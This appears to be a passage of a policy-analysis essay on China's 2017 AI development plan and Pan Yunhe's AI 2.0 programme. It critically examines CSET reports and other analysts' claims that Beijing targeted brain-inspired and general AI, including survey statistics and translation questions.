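In early 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and analysts began to reassess Chinese AI policy. Singer and Sheehan start their history in 2017 with the AIDP and do not discuss AI 2.0. They write that MOST led until early 2020, when the internet regulator became dominant, and that the NDRC, the economic planning ministry, gained influence after 2022. The victory over its rivals that Laskai had described for MOST was therefore short-lived.

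They also give a reason to doubt that the 2017 agenda steered Chinese research in the right direction. Chinese leaders at the time saw AI mainly as a set of applications, such as face and speech recognition, and did not foresee what generative models could do. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 showed that China had fallen behind. Pan's five directions did not include large language models either, although in his cross-media direction he did anticipate models that handle more than text.

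In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, which aims for AI devices and applications to reach a "penetration rate" of 90% by 2030. Sheehan compares the plan with the AIDP and with Internet Plus, after which it was named, but does not mention AI 2.0. He says the NDRC wrote the plan, while ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes a broader effort across the government, coordinated by the NDRC. The ChinaTalk article mentions neither AI 2.0 nor the AIDP. The plan's descent from Internet Plus fits Ding's account of Chinese AI policy.

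AI 2.0 and the AIDP also do not come up in DigiChina's March 2026 forum on China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. One contributor, Martin Chorzempa, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Another, Ben Murphy of CSET, wrote that Chinese scientific breakthroughs come from state universities and institutes much more often than American ones do, and that policymakers worry that companies are failing to use them. The megaproject's 2018 awards fit that description.

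A third contributor, Charles Sun, explained how the state now influences companies. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and the AI company Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips because public contracts in effect require it. Triolo and Goodrich had predicted in 2018 that government purchasing would provide the real boost. If Sun is right, the state has more say over what companies build than it did in 2018, and it exercises that influence more through prices and contracts than through a research agenda.

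The research programme continued after the AI 2.0 megaproject was renamed the national project on new-generation AI. In November 2025 the project's office was inviting proposals for its first batch of 2025 projects, according to the Shanghai government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025).

Some of its scientists are still prominent too. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held its second study session on AI in April 2025, after one in 2018 and nearly eight years after the AIDP. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a member of Pan's advisory committee and the lead author of the 2017 article on hybrid intelligence. In a DigiChina forum on the session, Helen Toner of CSET called him an "old-school" researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, and took the choice as a sign that the Politburo had no special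 interest in newer developments such as large language models. The party may, however, have chosen him for his seniority as much as for his subject. Other contributors to the forum referred back to the AIDP, but none mentioned AI 2.0 or Zheng's part in it.

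## CSET's reading of the plan as a path to brain-inspired and general AI

*China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) argues that the most significant research in the AIDP was a state programme to "merge" human and artificial intelligence, and that Western discussion had missed it completely. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at CSET, published the paper in PRISM, a journal of the US National Defense University. In later CSET reports, they and their colleagues extended the argument from brain research to general AI. If they are right, the State Council was aiming at something far more ambitious than Pan had proposed in 2016.

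### The argument in PRISM

Hannas and Chang start with the plan's wording, reporting that "brain" (脑) appears 27 times and "brain-inspired" (类脑) about 20 times. The 27 presumably include the 20, since 类脑 contains 脑. The counts show that the plan includes brain research, but not how prominent it is, because Hannas and Chang give no counts for other terms.

CSET's analysts then assign two of the plan's eight theory categories, brain-inspired computing and hybrid intelligence, to brain research. Brain-inspired computing plainly belongs there. Much of the argument depends on whether hybrid intelligence, one of Pan's five directions, does too.

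Hannas and Chang conclude from the history of Chinese policy that China was combining brain research with AI before the government took up AI for its own sake. The State Council's 2006 science plan already had brain science and cognition among its main topics for basic research, whereas AI first appeared in a ministry-level notice in July 2015. In March 2016 the government approved the 15-year China Brain Project. Two months later Xi Jinping told an assembly of scientists that mapping the brain's connections could guide the development of intelligent technology. That July the State Council made brain science a major project in its five-year science plan, which mentioned AI but did not give it the same status.

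This chronology is useful, but it weakens CSET's case. The AIDP's drafters listed brain science among the supporting programmes because it already had its own megaproject. None of the 16 tasks in the 2018 call for proposals was named for brain-inspired AI, though one was for new neural networks.

Finally, Hannas and Chang connect the State Council's aim of a "first-mover advantage" in AI with a scenario from the AI safety literature, in which a country with an early lead uses its AI to extend that lead until nobody can catch up. But the phrase is also ordinary business language, and nothing they quote from the plan describes such a process. They themselves thought China was unlikely to reach general AI through brain research within five years, and worried more about devices that link brains to computers.

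Hannas and Chang also overstate how much other analysts had missed. Kania had already named both hybrid intelligence and brain-inspired computing in her August 2017 summary of the plan. Hannas and Chang added an account of the neuroscience behind those terms, most of it from *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues 2020).

For that study they identified 30 Chinese institutes working mainly on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping or brain-computer interfaces. They also counted Chinese-language papers on brain-inspired AI, which rose from 58 in 2015 to 102 in 2016, then fell to 80 in 2017, the year of the AIDP. Co-author Jennifer Wang, a computational neuroscientist, thought some provincial institutes had taken the new money in 2016 and carried on with their existing research, but she also saw a core of scientists with a real interest in the subject.

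Some of those scientists openly aimed for general AI. In January 2016, Zeng Yi and two co-authors wrote that the goal was eventually to "reach and go beyond human-level intelligence". Zeng and several other leading figures in the study worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whereas AI 2.0 came from the CAE. The AIDP seems to have drawn on both communities, but CSET's analysts followed only one.

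Hannas and Chang mention neither Pan Yunhe nor AI 2.0 in the PRISM article. (The 2020 study profiles a Professor Pan at Zhejiang University, but this is Pan Gang, who works on brain-computer interfaces.) In both texts they call Xu Bo, director of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the chair of the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee. Triolo and Goodrich's list and the biography from Pan's publisher both identify Pan as the committee's head, so unless Xu held the post for a time in between, Xu's title is a mistake. Calling Xu the chair also leaves Pan out of the one place where readers of the article might have come across him.

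The article does contain traces of Pan's programme. Hannas and Chang quote Xu as saying in 2019 that large areas of swarm intelligence, human-machine hybrid intelligence and autonomous intelligence remained unexplored. Those are three of Pan's five directions. Hannas and Chang also quote a passage from the AIDP's strategic goals that includes all three alongside brain-inspired intelligence.

### The survey of Chinese scientists

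Hannas and Chang report in the article that 74% of Chinese AI scientists believed brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI. They do not give the sample size, which is in the 2020 study.

Between January and March 2020, Hannas and colleagues sent an anonymous online survey of 42 questions to nearly 850 researchers in China. Only 49 completed it, a response rate of 5.8%. Of these, 24 specialised in brain-inspired AI and 25 worked in other areas of AI or neuroscience. CSET sent reminders during the Chinese New Year holiday, as COVID-19 was spreading. Hannas and colleagues describe the survey as exploratory.

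The 74% therefore represents 36 people. Even if the 49 respondents had been a random sample, the true share could have been from about 60% to 84%. The respondents may well have been atypical, since researchers who believe in a field have more reason to answer questions about it. Among the specialists, 83% expected general AI, compared with 64% of the others, but with groups this small the gap could easily be due to chance.

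The question also set no time limit. Respondents were asked whether brain-inspired research would lead to "human-equivalent intelligence or better", and 63% of those who thought so expected it to take more than ten years. The answers are some evidence of what Chinese researchers hoped their field would achieve, but little evidence of what the State Council wanted, because none of the reported questions covered that.

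### What "hybrid" means

Hannas and Chang translate 混合 as "merger", but the word usually means "mixed" or "hybrid", as in hybrid cars. In a note to the 2020 study, they trace it to the AIDP's phrase 人机混合智能, which they translate there as "human-machine hybrid intelligence". "Merger" suggests that the parts become one, while a hybrid system can keep them separate.

In 2020 Hannas and colleagues used "merge" both figuratively, to mean AI that works better with people, for example in supporting decisions, and literally, to mean removing the distinction between how AI and the brain operate. By 2022 they had moved towards the literal sense. They described a start-up, NeuraMatrix, that wanted to enhance healthy people's thinking with implanted devices, and said this fulfilled the AIDP's goal of a merger, which some readers had misinterpreted "as metaphor".

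The AIDP's entry on hybrid intelligence gives them some support because it includes "brain-computer collaboration", the only item in the entry that mentions the brain. The others include systems with a person in the loop, cloud robots and cooperation between groups of people and machines.

The entry also covers intuitive reasoning, causal models and associative memory. These sound closer to brain science, but by CSET's own definition they are brain-inspired only as a metaphor. The 2020 study lists all three as examples of "weak" brain-inspired AI, which imitates higher mental skills by any method that works. The study was mainly concerned with the "strong" kind, which reproduces the computations of real neurons.

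Pan used several different phrases for the relationship between people and machines, and they do not all point the same way.

| Passage in Pan's 2016 paper | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Hybrid systems are "formed by cooperation between computer and humans" | Cooperation |
| Human intelligence is biological and "different from that of AI" | Cooperation, since the two remain distinct |
| Research should integrate biological-intelligence systems with machine-intelligence systems | Either; Pan expects better decisions "due to collaboration" |
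| AI 2.0 will move towards "high-level human-machine collaboration and fusion" | Both |
| AI 2.0 will enter human life "to the point of being a part of the human body" | Merger |

The last passage is the best evidence in Pan's paper for CSET's reading, but Pan applied it specifically to hybrid intelligence. His examples are more modest: wearable devices, exoskeletons, smart vehicles and surgery. An exoskeleton does not need a connection to the brain, and Pan does not discuss implants.

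Pan also had no separate direction for brain-inspired AI. His one example from brain mapping is EyeWire, a game in which volunteers coloured in nerve cells, and he used it to show what a well-organised crowd could do, not how brain maps could improve AI. Pan's paper therefore gives a little support to the literal merger in CSET's account, but almost none to the project of copying the brain.

### General AI in the later reports

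In *China's Advanced AI Research* (July 2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues extended the argument to general AI as a whole. They described ten Chinese organisations on each of three routes: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and brain-computer interfaces or brain-like chips. The mainstream list includes Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. In its five-year investment plan, Huawei assumed that general AI would arrive by 2030.

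These cases show that large Chinese companies were talking openly about general AI by 2021. They are weaker evidence about the AIDP, since American companies had the same ambition without a state plan. The descriptions of the organisations mention neither Pan Yunhe nor AI 2.0, but Gao Wen, who directed one of them, Pengcheng Lab in Shenzhen, also wrote the 2017 article on cross-media intelligence and joined Pan's advisory committee. According to Hannas and colleagues, Gao expected narrow AI to develop into general AI, and was turning to brain-inspired methods because he doubted that traditional ones would be enough. So at least one prominent contributor to AI 2.0 came to hold views close to those CSET found in the plan.

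By January 2025, CSET's analysts had turned to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argued that American companies were betting on this one approach while China pursued several. It quoted prominent Chinese scientists who doubted that language models alone would lead to general AI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compared China's work on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal was the Moon.

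CSET also searched for Chinese papers on the weaknesses of language models and chose 24 as examples. Several of these are about making the models work better, for instance by fine-tuning them more cheaply, so they do not show that the researchers wanted a different route to general AI. The report's own doubts about the models' reasoning are also out of date, because the models have since improved greatly. Its evidence that Chinese institutions were funding several approaches is stronger. In 2023, for example, Beijing's city government called for "new paths" to general AI, including brain-inspired systems and robots that learn from their surroundings.

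Hannas and colleagues again mention neither Pan nor AI 2.0, though some of their evidence recalls his programme. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a senior science official and former president of Zhejiang University, said that China should explore several routes to general AI, including group intelligence, human-machine hybrid intelligence, autonomous decision-making and robots that learn by acting in the world. The first three correspond to directions in Pan's 2016 paper, though Pan had not presented them as routes to general AI. A Chinese newspaper reported the speech under a headline about AI's "3.0 stage".

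Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, makes the most direct claim about the AIDP. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that the plan made artificial general intelligence (AGI) a research target, and that the goal then moved from implicit to explicit. He was arguing against analysts who saw the "AI+" plan of August 2025 mainly as a drive to spread existing AI through the economy.

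Johnson relies on two phrases from the AIDP. One is "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", which contains the Chinese term for general AI. But it is only the last topic the plan lists under big-data intelligence, and it has no deadline or programme of its own.

The other phrase refers to AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, a system generalises if it works well on data it did not see in training. Even a narrow system, such as one that recognises faces, needs to do this. The Chinese word for "generalization" (泛化) is also different from the one for "general" (通用). The phrase comes from the plan's aims for advanced machine learning, which Pan's paper had anticipated. It fits a wish for better machine learning at least as well as it fits a commitment to general AI.

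Johnson also contradicts himself. He quotes the term for general AI from the AIDP, but later in the brief he writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use it. His evidence for later years is better. Beijing set up Zhu's institute in 2020 with support from MOST, and in April 2025 Shanghai issued a notice on general AI that named brain-inspired and group intelligence among its subfields. General AI clearly became a policy goal in some places, but this does not show that the State Council had already adopted it in 2017. Johnson does not mention Pan or AI 2.0 either.

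### Translating "general AI"

Part of the disagreement comes from the term 通用人工智能. In a note, Hannas and colleagues quote Fynn Heide of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who found that translators render it as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context. An English reader may take the first to mean a machine equal to a human being and the last to mean software with many uses.

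In 2022 Hannas and colleagues argued for translating the Chinese term as "general AI". The Chinese puts "general" before "artificial intelligence", so in their view the term means a general form of AI and need not imply a copy of human intelligence. They used it for broadly capable systems that can act on their own in new situations. This usage avoids some confusion, but also makes it easier to conclude that China is seeking general AI, because many ordinary improvements would count as steps towards it.

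CSET's analysts have used different definitions of general AI. The 2020 survey asked about intelligence equal to a human's or better. The 2022 report rejected that standard, and the 2025 report defined general AI as matching or exceeding most human cognitive skills. The survey's 74% figure therefore can't support the 2022 definition.

Pan's position on general AI also depends on how the term is defined. He wanted machine learning to become more general, which fits the 2022 definition. But he thought machines were unlikely to surpass human general intelligence before about 2076, long after the AIDP's final target date. That view does not rule out AI that equals human intelligence, but it makes him an unlikely source for a plan to build superhuman general AI by 2030.

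The only source for his September 2025 remark about training specialised large models before general ones is a short news digest, which is thin evidence for his exact view. But the remark suggests that he accepted general-purpose models as a goal and questioned the usual practice of training them first. Wu had made a similar point in 2024, when he said AI was moving towards cooperation between large and small models.
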